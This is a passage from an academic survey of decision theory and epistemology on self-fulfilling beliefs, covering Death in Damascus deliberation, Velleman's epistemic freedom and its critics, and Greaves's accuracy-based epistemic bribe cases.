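If she becomes sure that she will go to Aleppo, staying in Damascus looks better, and if she becomes sure that she will stay, going to Aleppo looks better. Her confidence in either choice is therefore self-defeating. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a related case, in which an agent defies any prediction he sees. Nobody can show him a correct prediction, but someone might well make one and keep it secret.

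### Deliberating step by step

Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent calculates each act's expected value using her current credences, becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the better act, and repeats these steps until her credences stop changing.

Suppose the traveller starts with p = 0.6 and always shifts p by a quarter of the difference between the two expected values. Aleppo is worth 0.4 and Damascus 0.6, so she lowers p by 0.05, to 0.55. The difference is now 0.1, so she lowers p to 0.525. She gets closer and closer to 0.5, where the two cities are equally good. (Small steps matter here. If she shifted p by the whole difference each time, she would go back and forth between 0.6 and 0.4 for ever.)

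If the journey to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 0.1, going there is worth 0.9 − p. The two values are equal when 0.9 − p = p, so she settles at p = 0.45.

She still has to go somewhere. Frank Arntzenius, who built a decision theory on Skyrms's model, lets deliberation end in a mixed decision, which is simply having these credences when deliberation stops. Joyce says she may pick either city, because at that point neither looks better to her. He no longer treats her credences as plain predictions, and takes them to measure how strongly she is drawn to each city. But once she is on the road to Aleppo and sure she will arrive, she will wish she had stayed. Tossing a coin wouldn't help if the book's prediction already reflected the result.

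The version in which going to Aleppo carries a penalty of 0.1 is awkward for causal decision theory. The traveller believes that she will meet Death wherever she goes, so an evidential decision theorist values Aleppo at −0.1 and Damascus at 0 and advises her to stay in Damascus. That seems more sensible than the causal decision theorist's advice, which is only that staying and making the pointless trip to Aleppo are both permissible.

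Levi can avoid the problem by denying that it is a proper decision, as he does with Newcomb's problem. But the traveller has to go or stay, and she can't calculate what either is worth without a credence about where Death will be. That credence is tied to p, her prediction of her own choice, so the prediction is useful in this case.

When predictions are imperfect, it also matters how an agent draws conclusions from her own inclinations. In an example of Andy Egan's, you can shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10 to you, missing −10, and not shooting 0. In the population you come from, 30 percent have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 percent shoot, compared with 10 percent of those without it. Your credence that you have the lesion starts at 0.3, so shooting has an expected value of 4 and looks like the better choice. But the more you lean towards shooting,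 the more likely it seems that you have the lesion, and when your credence reaches 0.5, the expected value of shooting falls to 0.

Joyce gives two answers to where deliberation settles. You could hold fixed that 75 percent of people who shoot have the lesion, as do 12.5 percent of those who don't, and let your inclination to shoot change your view of how the lesion affects you. Deliberation then settles at a credence of 0.6 that you will shoot. Or you could hold fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, since you are probably no exception to them, and deliberation settles at 0.4. Joyce prefers the second answer, which treats your choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but admits he has no principled argument against the first.

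### Choices that reinforce themselves

Now replace Death with a benefactor who has also predicted where the traveller will go, and has left a prize worth 1 in that city. The values are the other way round:

- going to Aleppo: p
- staying in Damascus: 1 − p

Using the same rule and starting from the same credence of 0.6, the traveller now moves away from 0.5:

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Death | Benefactor |
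|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After one step | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| After two steps | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| After three steps | 0.513 | 0.838 |
| Where it ends | 0.5 | 1 |

If she had started at 0.4 with the benefactor, she would have ended at 0. At exactly 0.5 she would be indifferent between the cities, but the slightest inclination toward one would grow until she was certain to choose it. Both choices are ratifiable, because whichever city she decides on, she will expect the prize to be there.

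With Death, the traveller's starting credence doesn't affect where she ends up, and she can't reach certainty by deliberating. With the benefactor, she ends up certain and correct, but her starting credence determines what she is certain of. Joyce once wrote that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. But here, her inclination towards Aleppo is good evidence that the prize is there. His later work allows an agent to use information about her own likely acts when it bears on what those acts would cause.

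A self-reinforcing choice can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the journey again takes 0.1 off the value of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth p − 0.1, and the balance point rises to 0.55. If the traveller's initial probability of going to Aleppo is 0.6, Aleppo is worth 0.5 and Damascus 0.4, so she grows surer that she will go, and she ends up with 0.9 after the journey is subtracted from the prize. If she had started at 0.5, she would have stayed at home and had the whole prize. Her evidence about the benefactor is the same in both cases, and either belief about where she will go would turn out to be true. Velleman thinks that an agent in this position may believe whichever she likes.

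## May an agent believe something because believing it would make it true?

Velleman's claim that the traveller may believe whichever she likes follows from his general view of self-fulfilling beliefs. He thinks that if a belief would make itself true, and the opposite belief would too, the agent may adopt either without going against her evidence. She can then choose whichever she would prefer to be true. People usually call choosing a belief on this basis wishful thinking and regard it as a mistake.

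### The climber and the millionaire

William James thought that believing something because the belief would make it true isn't always a mistake. In a passage reproduced in *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee 1999), he imagines being stuck on a mountain in the Alps, where he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. Confidence would steady his feet, and he might manage a jump that would otherwise be impossible. But suppose he has just read *The Ethics of Belief*, W. K. Clifford's attack on believing without sufficient evidence, and thinks it would be sinful to rely on an untested ability. He then hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair, and falls.

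The climber's confidence helps him, but it doesn't guarantee that he will land safely. H. H. Price, in a Gifford lecture also called *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, describes a man crossing a river on a narrow plank. Believing that he will get across makes it more likely that he will, but he will still fall if lightning strikes the plank or if he turns his head to watch a passing falcon. Confidence can also do harm, as when a patient with influenza who is sure he has recovered gets up too soon and relapses. Price thinks overconfident people also believe that their confidence is enough to ensure success.

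These are everyday examples, not measurements. The placebo and classroom experiments described earlier tested other effects of expectations. To find out whether people jump further when they feel confident, a similar experiment would have to change climbers' confidence without changing their skill. James's climber therefore needs some reason to think that confidence would help him, and some idea of how much, before he can appeal to its effects.

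Philosophers often avoid this uncertainty by using an invented case, which Antill credits to Mark Johnston. An eccentric millionaire who can read minds knocks on your door. She promises you a million dollars if you believe that you are going to be a millionaire too, and you know that she keeps her promises. You have no other way to become a millionaire, so you will be one if and only if you believe that you will. The payment would make your belief true, unlike the payment in Alston's example, where you are offered $500,000,000 for believing that the United States is still a British colony.

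### Velleman's epistemic freedom

Velleman's argument for accepting the offer runs as follows:

1. The rules about evidence exist to help people arrive at true beliefs.
2. A rule against forming a belief that you know would be true if you formed it wouldn't serve that purpose.
3. You know that the belief that you will be a millionaire would be true if you formed it, and so would the belief that you won't.
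4. So you may form either belief.

Velleman accepts that you need evidence to keep a belief, but here you will have it as soon as you form the belief, because holding it shows that the millionaire will pay. He describes this as running towards the evidence rather than ahead of it. Since your evidence doesn't favour one belief over the other, you may let your wish for the money decide. The wish isn't evidence that you will be rich, but Velleman thinks you don't need any further evidence. He calls this latitude "epistemic freedom".

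Many philosophers now defend similar views. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* lists Andrew Reisner, Rik Peels, Jonathan Drake, Matthew Kopec and Thomas Raleigh among them. Most don't specify how likely the claim was before anyone believed it, but Raleigh explicitly allows people to believe an improbable claim if believing it would make it true.

Reisner's example is a game in which the number on a screen depends on what a player, Alice, believes it will be. Joodi (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in Contemporary Epistemology*, describes two versions. In one, 2 is the only number that will appear if Alice believes it will. In the other, either 2 or −2 will appear if she believes it will, so she has no more reason to believe one than the other. Philosophers compare her to Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two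 equally good bales of hay. Reisner thinks Alice can be justified in leaping to a belief, because she knows it will be true once she has it.

### Permissivism and believing at will

If Velleman is right, then so are permissivists, who hold that a single body of evidence can allow different attitudes to the same claim. Their opponents defend uniqueness, the view that the evidence always allows at most one. Kopec and Michael Titelbaum illustrate the argument with an example in which God offers to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe that it will, and to keep it dry if you believe that it won't. Either belief is certain to be true if you form it, so it seems that either would be justified.

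This is a radical form of permissivism. Many people think two experts can reasonably weigh the same evidence differently. But as Antill (2018) points out in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, hardly anyone thinks that one rule, applied to one person in one situation, could allow her either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it.

Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness by arguing that the ordinary standards of rational belief don't apply to self-fulfilling beliefs, because those standards concern only truths that are independent of the mind. That restriction seems too strong, since someone can have good or bad evidence about whether she is in a bad mood, even though this depends on her mind. A defender of uniqueness would do better to exclude only truths that depend on the belief in question.

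Velleman's view also bears on whether people can believe things at will. Bernard Williams argued that nobody could knowingly do so. If you knew you had decided to believe something regardless of whether it was true, you couldn't regard the result as a belief about how things are. Against this, Barbara Winters pointed out that what causes a belief needn't be what sustains it. If believing that you will be a millionaire would make it true, you might form the belief because you want the money, and keep it because you can see that it is now true.

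Peels illustrates the same possibility with Dr Transparent, a mind-reader who will pay you if you form a certain belief within a minute. If getting the reward would make the belief true, you can adopt it deliberately without deceiving yourself. Even if this works, it gives people very limited control over their beliefs, and it wouldn't help anyone collect the money in Alston's example.

### Grice's bootstrapping objection

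H. P. Grice objected to beliefs of this kind in a discussion of intention. Imagine that you will go to London only if you accept that you will go. Other people can observe that you accept it and conclude that you are going. But you can't come to accept it on that evidence, because you don't have the evidence until you have accepted it. Applied to the millionaire's offer, the argument is:

1. You may form a belief only if you already have enough evidence for it.
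2. The only thing that could show that you will be a millionaire is your believing that you will.
3. Before you form the belief, you don't have that evidence.
4. So you may not form it.

Philosophers call the forbidden move bootstrapping, because the belief would have to pull itself up by its own support.

The argument doesn't apply to everyone who receives such an offer. Someone who knows that she always ends up believing good news has evidence beforehand that she will believe this, and therefore that she will be rich. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, set such cases aside as unproblematic. The difficulty arises for an agent who doesn't know what she will end up believing.

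Grice's reasoning seems to lead to an even stronger conclusion for that agent. When you open the door, you don't believe you will be a millionaire, and you know you won't be one unless you believe it. So it seems you should conclude that you won't be one, and that Velleman is telling you to believe something against your evidence.

Antill thinks this conclusion comes from a mistaken picture of reasoning, in which you collect all your evidence before working out what it supports. Whether you will be a millionaire depends on what you believe when you finish thinking, not on what you believed when you opened the door. So lacking the belief at the start is no evidence that you will be poor.

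To find out whether you will be a millionaire, you need to know whether you believe that you will. But to find out whether you believe it, you have to consider whether it is true, as Moran observed about the belief that it is raining. That returns you to the original question. Antill concludes that your evidence doesn't support believing the claim, disbelieving it, or even suspending judgement, because suspending judgement would require you to decide that the evidence was inconclusive.

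I think Antill is right that Grice's argument doesn't show that pessimism is the rational response. A person who concludes she won't be a millionaire will be correct, but only because she concluded it. Her pessimism supports itself, just as the optimism Grice forbids does. Its only advantage is that she started without the optimistic belief.

### Antill's distinction

Antill therefore agrees with Velleman that the evidence doesn't settle what to believe about the millionaire's offer. He denies that this leaves you free to believe what you like. His main argument is:

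1. To believe that something is so, you must answer the question whether it is so.
2. A good enough reason for answering "yes" must also be a reason against answering "no", because the two answers can't both be right.
3. The fact that your belief would be true supports "yes" and "no" equally.
4. So it isn't a good enough reason for either answer.

Choosing what to do is different from choosing what to believe. If you are thirsty and someone offers you lemonade and iced tea, your thirst is a good enough reason to take either, since the two drinks can be equally good. But a claim and its denial can't both be true, and you can know that whatever you answer will be correct without having an answer.

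Antill argues that Velleman confuses getting a true belief with finding out what is true. In practice there is usually no difference, since the best way to make sure that your belief about tomorrow's weather will be true is to find out what the weather will be. But you can know that a self-fulfilling belief would be true if you held it, and still not know what will happen. Suppose that believing you will be a millionaire would make you one. You may still never become a millionaire, because you never form the belief.

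Wanting the money would be a reason to get yourself to believe you will be rich, if you could, but it doesn't help answer whether you will be. Some philosophers say that a person facing two equally good options, like Buridan's ass, can pick one for no further reason. Antill replies that picking between two beliefs, each of which would be true if you held it, would give you a true belief but leave the question unanswered. Nor is an arbitrary pick what Velleman describes, since he thinks you can choose the belief because you want the money.

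Velleman could reject Antill's starting point and say that the aim of belief is just to have true beliefs. Antill answers that this would make believing too much like guessing, since a believer wants to know how things are, not only to be correct. A quiz show contestant has everything a guesser could want if the host promises to make her guess correct whatever she says.

*Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* (2021) raises another problem for the simple aim. It argues that there are claims about your own beliefs that you couldn't be wrong in believing but still shouldn't believe, because believing them would immediately make your beliefs worse overall. A defender of epistemic freedom could accept this and limit the freedom to beliefs that don't have this effect, but then knowing that you would be right would no longer be enough to make a belief permissible.

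Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* discusses proposals to use machine learning to predict which treatments incapacitated patients would want. Developers train such a system to make accurate predictions, but they can correct an inaccurate one by changing the prediction, or someone can change the patient's preferences to match it. Sharadin imagines a doctor whose system has predicted that a patient wants radiation. When the patient says he prefers surgery, the doctor shows him gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps. If this changes his mind, the prediction becomes accurate, even though it was wrong about what he wanted before the doctor intervened. Sharadin's objection is moral, and he doesn't discuss whether self-fulfilling beliefs are rational. But his example shows that if we judge beliefs only by their accuracy, we can't distinguish discovering a fact from producing it.

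### Marxen and the toothbrush

Marxen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose your toothbrush has a month of use left, and you have strong evidence that you will use it again. If you became convinced that you would never use it again, you would throw it away, which would make your belief true. But the belief still seems clearly irrational.

Marxen's explanation is that rational beliefs are safe to act on:

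1. If it is rational for you to believe something, it is rational for you to act as if it were probably true.
2. It isn't rational to act as if an improbable claim were probable just because it would be true if you believed it.
3. So it isn't rational to believe an improbable claim just because it would be true if you believed it.

Buying a new toothbrush today would make sense if you were probably never going to use your current one again, but as things stand it would be a waste of money.

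In Marxen's main example, Friedrich knows from his careful records that his working days are rarely terrible. When one is, it is almost always because he firmly believes that it will be, which makes him depressed. After a terrible day he needs to see his therapist, and the only time he could go tomorrow is lunchtime, when he is due to meet his inflexible in-laws. If today were probably going to be terrible, he should cancel the lunch and buy them an expensive gift to apologise. But the probability is only 0.05, so he should do neither.

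For a simpler example, suppose someone offers Friedrich a bet that pays £10 if the day is terrible and costs him £10 if it isn't, and he knows that taking it won't affect what he believes. If the probability of a terrible day were 0.9, the bet's expected value would be £8. At 0.05 it is −£9, so he should refuse it.

A permissivist can reply that the first premise compares two different moments. Friedrich shouldn't cancel lunch now, but once he is convinced that the day will be terrible, it almost certainly will be, so he should then cancel. Perhaps a rational belief only has to be safe to act on once you have it. The permissivist can add that we find Marxen's examples irrational partly because the beliefs are unwelcome. Nobody wants to waste a toothbrush or have a terrible day, whereas James's climber wants to reach the other side.

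The bet is the best answer to this reply, because it works for welcome beliefs too. Suppose the climber has a 0.9 chance of landing safely if he becomes confident and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, and there is only a 0.1 chance that he will become confident. The overall probability that he will land is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Before he has become confident, he shouldn't accept an even bet that he will land if the bet would do nothing for his confidence. If his belief had to be reasonable given what he knows then, he shouldn't hold it either. The permissivist's weaker requirement allows the belief, but the permissivist must then say that something can be rational for him to believe and foolish for him to rely on.

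Marxen's argument covers only improbable claims, so it doesn't rule out believing that it will rain in Canberra if rain and dry weather were equally likely beforehand. But it does undermine Kopec and Titelbaum's reason for permitting that belief. If the toothbrush belief is irrational, a belief isn't justified just because it would certainly be true if you formed it, so permissivists need a further argument about Canberra.

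### Silva's defence

In another paper, *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen points to a conflict between permitting self-fulfilling beliefs and an attractive rule about "or": if it is rational to believe something, it is also rational to believe that either it or something else is true. By this rule, if it is rational to believe that you will be a millionaire, it is also rational to believe that either you will be a millionaire or it will snow in Canberra at midsummer. But you could believe this without believing either half of it. The millionaire wouldn't pay you, because you wouldn't believe that you will be a millionaire, and your belief would almost certainly be false. The rule therefore seems to extend the permission to believe the self-fulfilling claim to a belief that doesn't fulfil itself.

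Silva (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, defends self-fulfilling beliefs against an objection based on such a rule. He holds that it is rational to form and keep at least some of them without strong evidence. If so, the common view that a rational belief always needs sufficient evidence is false. One way to remove the conflict would be to apply the rule only to conclusions you draw from beliefs you already have. Once you believe that you will be a millionaire, you can harmlessly infer that you will be a millionaire or it will snow, because the millionaire is going to pay you.

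Silva's earlier work with Eyal Tal gives a positive reason to allow such beliefs. Tal and Silva ask how it could be irrational to hold a belief that you know can't be mistaken. They consider the principle that it is rational to believe something if and only if your evidence puts you in a position to know it. When you understand the millionaire's offer, your evidence shows that you would know you will be rich if you believed it, even though it doesn't show that you will be rich. The principle also explains why you shouldn't adopt a self-defeating belief, since you can't know something that would be false if you believed it.

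They admit that the principle has a drawback. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the principle implies that a careful person fooled by a perfect forgery has an irrational belief. They consider a looser version, which rules out a belief only when it is rational for you to think that you aren't in a position to know it. But a one-year-old has no concept of being in a position to know, so this version seems to make it rational for her to believe anything.

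The principle has another difficulty in the millionaire case. Normally, you can be in a position to know something only if it is true, so you can't be in a position to know both that you will be a millionaire and that you won't. Tal and Silva need a looser sense, in which you are in a position to know whatever you would know if you believed it. Someone who accepts Antill's distinction will reply that this describes knowledge you could acquire, not an answer you already have reason to give.

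### Commitment and the timing of evidence

Joodi agrees with Antill's conclusion but thinks the argument for it needs strengthening. Among other things, he distinguishes believing a claim from committing yourself to it. Someone can act as if a claim were true, for practical purposes, without being convinced of it. Joodi suspects that people who seem to adopt a self-fulfilling belief by choice are really making this kind of commitment.

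That is plausible for the climber, who might jump wholeheartedly while still unsure that he will land. It is less helpful against the millionaire case, because a competent mind-reader will notice if you only act as if you will be rich, and will keep her money. Joodi's distinction may show that taking up the mind-reader's offer is harder than it looks, but it doesn't show that you would be irrational if you succeeded.

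Joodi also adds that evidence for a belief must exist when the belief is formed, while in these cases it comes afterwards. Velleman can answer that the evidence appears at the same moment as the belief. To rule this out, Joodi would have to require that the evidence come first, which is Grice's first premise and what Velleman rejects.

### Deciding first

Antill's own account of how to respond to the millionaire allows you to end up believing that you will be rich. He thinks you should decide whether to be a millionaire rather than what to believe. You consider what you could do with the money, such as helping your family or taking time to write a novel, and decide in favour. In making that decision, you also conclude that you will be a millionaire. He compares this to ordering in a restaurant, where the diner doesn't cook her dinner but knows what she will eat because she has chosen it.

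On this account, reasons for wanting something to be true can be reasons for believing it, but only when its truth is up to you. Reasons for wanting to have the belief are still not reasons for believing it. For example, if believing that you will be a millionaire would also make you cheerful, the cheerfulness would come from having the belief, so it wouldn't be a reason to decide to be a millionaire.

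The comparison doesn't fully support Antill's argument. A diner can place her order before she has any belief about what she will eat. In the millionaire case, all you can do is believe. If you "decide" to be rich but remain unconvinced that you will be, you will get nothing. Antill admits that he has no decisive argument that the outcome is under your control, and suggests comparing it to a wish that a fairy godparent has promised to grant. But a wish isn't a belief either, and the millionaire pays you only if you believe.

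His account is much more convincing when the agent has an ordinary act available. The student can weigh the benefits of studying against the drawbacks and, if the benefits are greater, decide to study without first becoming confident of passing. If she keeps her resolutions, her credence in passing then rises to 0.8.

None of the objections applies to her. She bases her new credence on evidence she already has, her decision, so she isn't bootstrapping. In forming it, she answers the question of how likely she is to pass, as Antill requires. The credence is also safe to act on in Marxen's sense, because it reflects her real chances once she has decided.

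The climber is in a harder position, but he too can begin with a decision. If his only alternative is to stay and face certain death, he should jump even if his chance of landing is only 0.18. He can decide to jump without believing that he will succeed, then commit himself to it, take a proper run-up and keep his eyes on the far side. If this steadies him, his chances improve, and he can become more confident for that reason. He would need Velleman's permission only if nothing except believing that he will land could steady him.

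## Which credence is right when holding it changes the odds?

Once the climber has decided to jump, he still has to settle how confident to be that he will land. Normally, an agent can estimate an outcome's chance, meaning how likely it really is, and adopt that number as her credence. But the climber's chance of landing depends on his confidence, so there is no number for him to adopt until he already has a credence.

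He could look for a fixed point, a credence that equals his chance of landing given that he holds it. Or he could look for the credence that would be most accurate if he held it. These two methods can give very different answers when a belief influences what it is about, though they agree when it doesn't.

### Scoring credences

Epistemic decision theory treats credences as options, like the acts in ordinary decision theory, but ranks them by how close they come to the truth. Most of the work on this topic uses the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster's expected inaccuracy, which is the expected value of her score, depends on her credence in rain as follows:

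- credence 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- credence 0.8: 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22
- credence 1: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.3

No credence does better than 0.7, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy will match the chance.

Philosophers use such scores to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) give the example of a forecaster with credence 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. One of these will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the two scores will add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 0.5 in each, they would add up to 0.5. The forecaster can therefore get closer to the truth without knowing anything about the weather. This argument assumes that changing her credences won't change the weather.

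### Promotion and Leap

Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption in a 2013 paper, using a set of cases that Konek and Levinstein later analysed in detail. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice can't pretend convincingly, so only her real credence matters. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and if his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance of clearing it is also x.

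To find the expected inaccuracy of a credence, we use the chance that the agent would have if she adopted it:

- Promotion: (1 − x) × (1 − x)² + x × x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²
- Leap: x × (1 − x)² + (1 − x) × x² = x(1 − x)

| Credence | Chance in Promotion | Expected inaccuracy in Promotion | Chance in Leap | Expected inaccuracy in Leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
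| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's case looks easy. If her credence is 0.25, she can work out that her chance is 0.75, so she is too pessimistic. If her credence is 0.75, she is too optimistic. Only 0.5 is a fixed point, and it also has the lowest expected inaccuracy. Greaves took it to be the only credence Alice may rationally have.

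Bob's case is harder because every credence is a fixed point, meaning that his chance of success will match whatever credence he adopts. But his expected inaccuracy is 0 only if he is certain, since a credence of 0.5 is always half a unit from the truth. Certainty of success and certainty of failure are therefore equally accurate, and both are more accurate than any credence in between. Bob presumably prefers to be certain of success because he wants to survive, but that reason has nothing to do with accuracy.

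The two methods conflict for the climber. Suppose his chance of landing rises linearly from 0.1, if he is sure he will fall, to 0.9, if he is sure he will land. With credence x, his chance is 0.1 + 0.8x, so the only fixed point, where his credence matches his chance, is 0.5. His expected inaccuracy is 0.1 + 0.6x − 0.6x², which is lowest (0.1) at the two extremes and highest (0.25) at the fixed point.

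If he aimed for accuracy and made himself certain of landing, he would know that his chance was only 0.9. Correcting his credence to 0.9 would lower his chance to 0.82, and correcting it to 0.82 would lower his chance to about 0.76. If he kept adjusting, his credence and his chance would both approach 0.5. He can keep the extra accuracy only by not adjusting his credence to match what he knows about his chances.

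### A bribe paid in true beliefs

Greaves's best-known case makes this conflict sharper. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and may come out to play in a minute. Each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − 0.5x, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

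Emily has eleven credences to score, one about the child she sees and one about each of the others. If she believes the evident truth and matches the chances, the first costs her nothing and each of the others costs 0.25:

0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5

If she denies that there is a child in front of her and is certain that the ten will come out, she is completely wrong about one child and completely right about the rest:

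1 + 10 × 0 = 1

For a credence of x in the visible child, with the other ten credences matching the chances, the total is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − 0.5x) × 0.5x = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

This rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so the less Emily trusts her eyes, the lower her expected penalty. With only four children in the summerhouse, every value of x would give an expected penalty of exactly 1, and with fewer than four she would do best to believe what she sees.

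Most readers think that Emily would be irrational to take the bribe. She has conclusive evidence of the child, and what the others do later has no bearing on whether the child is there now. Her denial also isn't self-fulfilling, because it would remain false, whereas Bob's certainty that he will clear the chasm would be true. Her situation is more like Alston's offer of money for believing an obvious falsehood, except that the reward is true beliefs instead of money.

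It is less clear that trading one false belief for many true ones is always irrational. The blog post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* compares Emily with a man in an example by David Christensen. The man, who is interested in fish, meets an expert and has a device that would replace one of his beliefs about fish with hers. Using it seems reasonable, even if he would also lose some true beliefs. According to the post, Emily's case differs because she would be looking at a child while believing that no child was there and that nothing was wrong with her eyes. She could avoid this conflict by also believing that she had taken a hallucinogenic drug, but then she would lose trust in her senses, a far more serious loss than a few facts about fish.

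That explains well what is wrong with Emily's denial, but it helps less with Leap, because no credence about the jump would conflict with anything Bob can see.

### Does the bribe really pay?

Joyce and Weatherson object that the calculation leaves out most of Emily's beliefs. Besides her credences about each of the eleven children, she has credences about claims that combine them, such as the claim that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are both outside or both not. Her credence in this claim starts at 0.5, which is its chance. If she takes the bribe, her credence falls to 0 even though the claim becomes certain to be true.

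They illustrate why combinations matter with two weather forecasters. Ankita is sure that one short storm will come, and thinks there is a 75 percent chance it comes on Wednesday and a 25 percent chance it comes on Thursday. Bojan is sure that every day will be dry. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Ankita's squared errors add up to 1.125 and Bojan's to 1, so Bojan scores better even though only Ankita expected a storm. If we instead score their credences in the three possible outcomes (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday, no storm), Ankita still gets 1.125 but Bojan gets 2.

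There are 2,048 possible stories about which of the eleven children are outside. An honest Emily divides her credence equally between the 1,024 in which the visible child is there, and her total score is about 0.999. If she takes the bribe, she gives credence 1 to a false story and 0 to the true one, so her score is 2, the worst possible for coherent credences. By this measure, she should refuse the bribe for the sake of accuracy alone.

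Joyce and Weatherson say that their result covers only a special kind of bribe, in which the agent must become certain of a falsehood. Their scoring method doesn't remove the temptation from Emily's original situation. If she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4, each of the others will come out with chance 0.8, and her expected score over the 2,048 stories falls slightly, from 0.999 to 0.994 (lower is more accurate). Another bribe could improve her score much more. If the other ten children were certain to come out as long as Emily was at most 90 percent sure of the child she sees, a credence of 0.9 would give her a score of 0.02. So scoring all her beliefs removes the most shocking recommendation, but she can still gain accuracy by ignoring her evidence.

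### Counting the effects of a credence

Whether Emily should take the bribe may also depend on whether the score should include the effects of adopting a credence. On a causal version of epistemic decision theory, an agent asks how accurate a credence would be if she adopted it. On an evidential version, she asks how accurate it is likely to be, supposing that she does adopt it. The answers can differ if a credence indicates something without causing it, as smoking indicates the gene. But Alice, Bob and Emily all know that their credences influence the outcome, so both versions imply that Alice should have credence 0.5, Bob should be certain one way or the other, and Emily should deny what she sees.

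In a third version, which follows Leonard Savage's older decision theory, the agent calculates with her present credences and ignores any influence that a new credence would have. Greaves objected that the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein reply that the correct division is into the most specific possibilities the agent can distinguish, because only these determine the accuracy of all her credences together. According to Joyce and Weatherson, only Emily's case, of Greaves's five, causes trouble for every version Greaves considers. Greaves argued that a theory based on accuracy alone can't capture our ordinary idea of rational belief.

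The causal and evidential versions drop the requirement that a rational credence be a fixed point. They endorse Alice's fixed point only because it happens to be her most accurate option. If Emily takes the bribe, she has credence 0 in something she has every reason to regard as certain.

Konek and Levinstein keep the requirement by separating the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. If Emily wants only accuracy, her best act is to make herself deny that the child is there, but the resulting credence fails their standard for beliefs because it doesn't fit the world. They count a person as irrational if she prefers other credences to her own, or ought to prefer them given her evidence. By this test, Alice must have a credence of 0.5, Bob may have any credence, and Emily must believe that the child she sees is there.

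The test needs an extra assumption. If Emily has taken the bribe, she is certain that no child is in front of her, so she is right about everything by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to judge her credences by the chances that her evidence reveals. They acknowledge that this principle would fail for a bribe that required false beliefs about the chances themselves.

One argument uses an analogy with two ways of making sure that your partner likes her birthday present. You could find out what she wants and buy it, or you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may be more reliable, but it achieves the match in the wrong way. Similarly, the rules of rational belief are a good means to accuracy if the agent achieves it by fitting her credences to the world.

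Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that those rules exist to help people acquire accurate beliefs. A car trader cares about what a car is worth, not how it came to have that value, but she should still take into account that a new car will lose value once she buys it. Similarly, someone pursuing accuracy should take into account how adopting a credence would affect its accuracy. This objection is strong against the claim that rational belief is a means to accuracy, but weaker against using accuracy only to assess the credences a person already has, which is all Konek and Levinstein's test does.

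### Evidence without the aim of accuracy

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, accepts that the two ideas conflict and gives up the aim of accuracy. In her main example, which is like Leap, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do one. Before hearing this, your credence that you would succeed, supposing your chance would equal your credence, was 0.5. Conditionalization therefore requires a credence of 0.5 now, but the causal and evidential versions both require 0 or 1.

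Carr thinks a credence of 0.5 is at least permissible. You might know from experience, or from a neuroscientist who has scanned your brain, that you tend to stay uncertain in situations like this one, and it would be odd if you had to ignore that to be rational. The teacher's information also favours success no more than failure. It would be strange for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

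She concludes that having accurate credences and having the credences your evidence supports are different goals. People seldom notice the difference because a belief usually doesn't affect whether it is true. On her view, some popular arguments in epistemology lose their support. Greaves and David Wallace, for example, had argued that agents should conditionalize because it gives them the greatest expected accuracy. The handstand example shows that their calculation doesn't measure what it appears to measure.

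To see why, calculate the expected inaccuracy of being certain that you will succeed, using your present credence of 0.5 and ignoring any effects:

0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 1² = 0.5

Yet you know that if you were certain, you would succeed and your inaccuracy would be 0. The figure of 0.5 includes situations in which you fail, and there it measures how far the number 1 is from the truth even though your credence isn't 1. Carr keeps this way of calculating because it agrees with conditionalization, but she says philosophers still have to explain why a rational person should care about the result.

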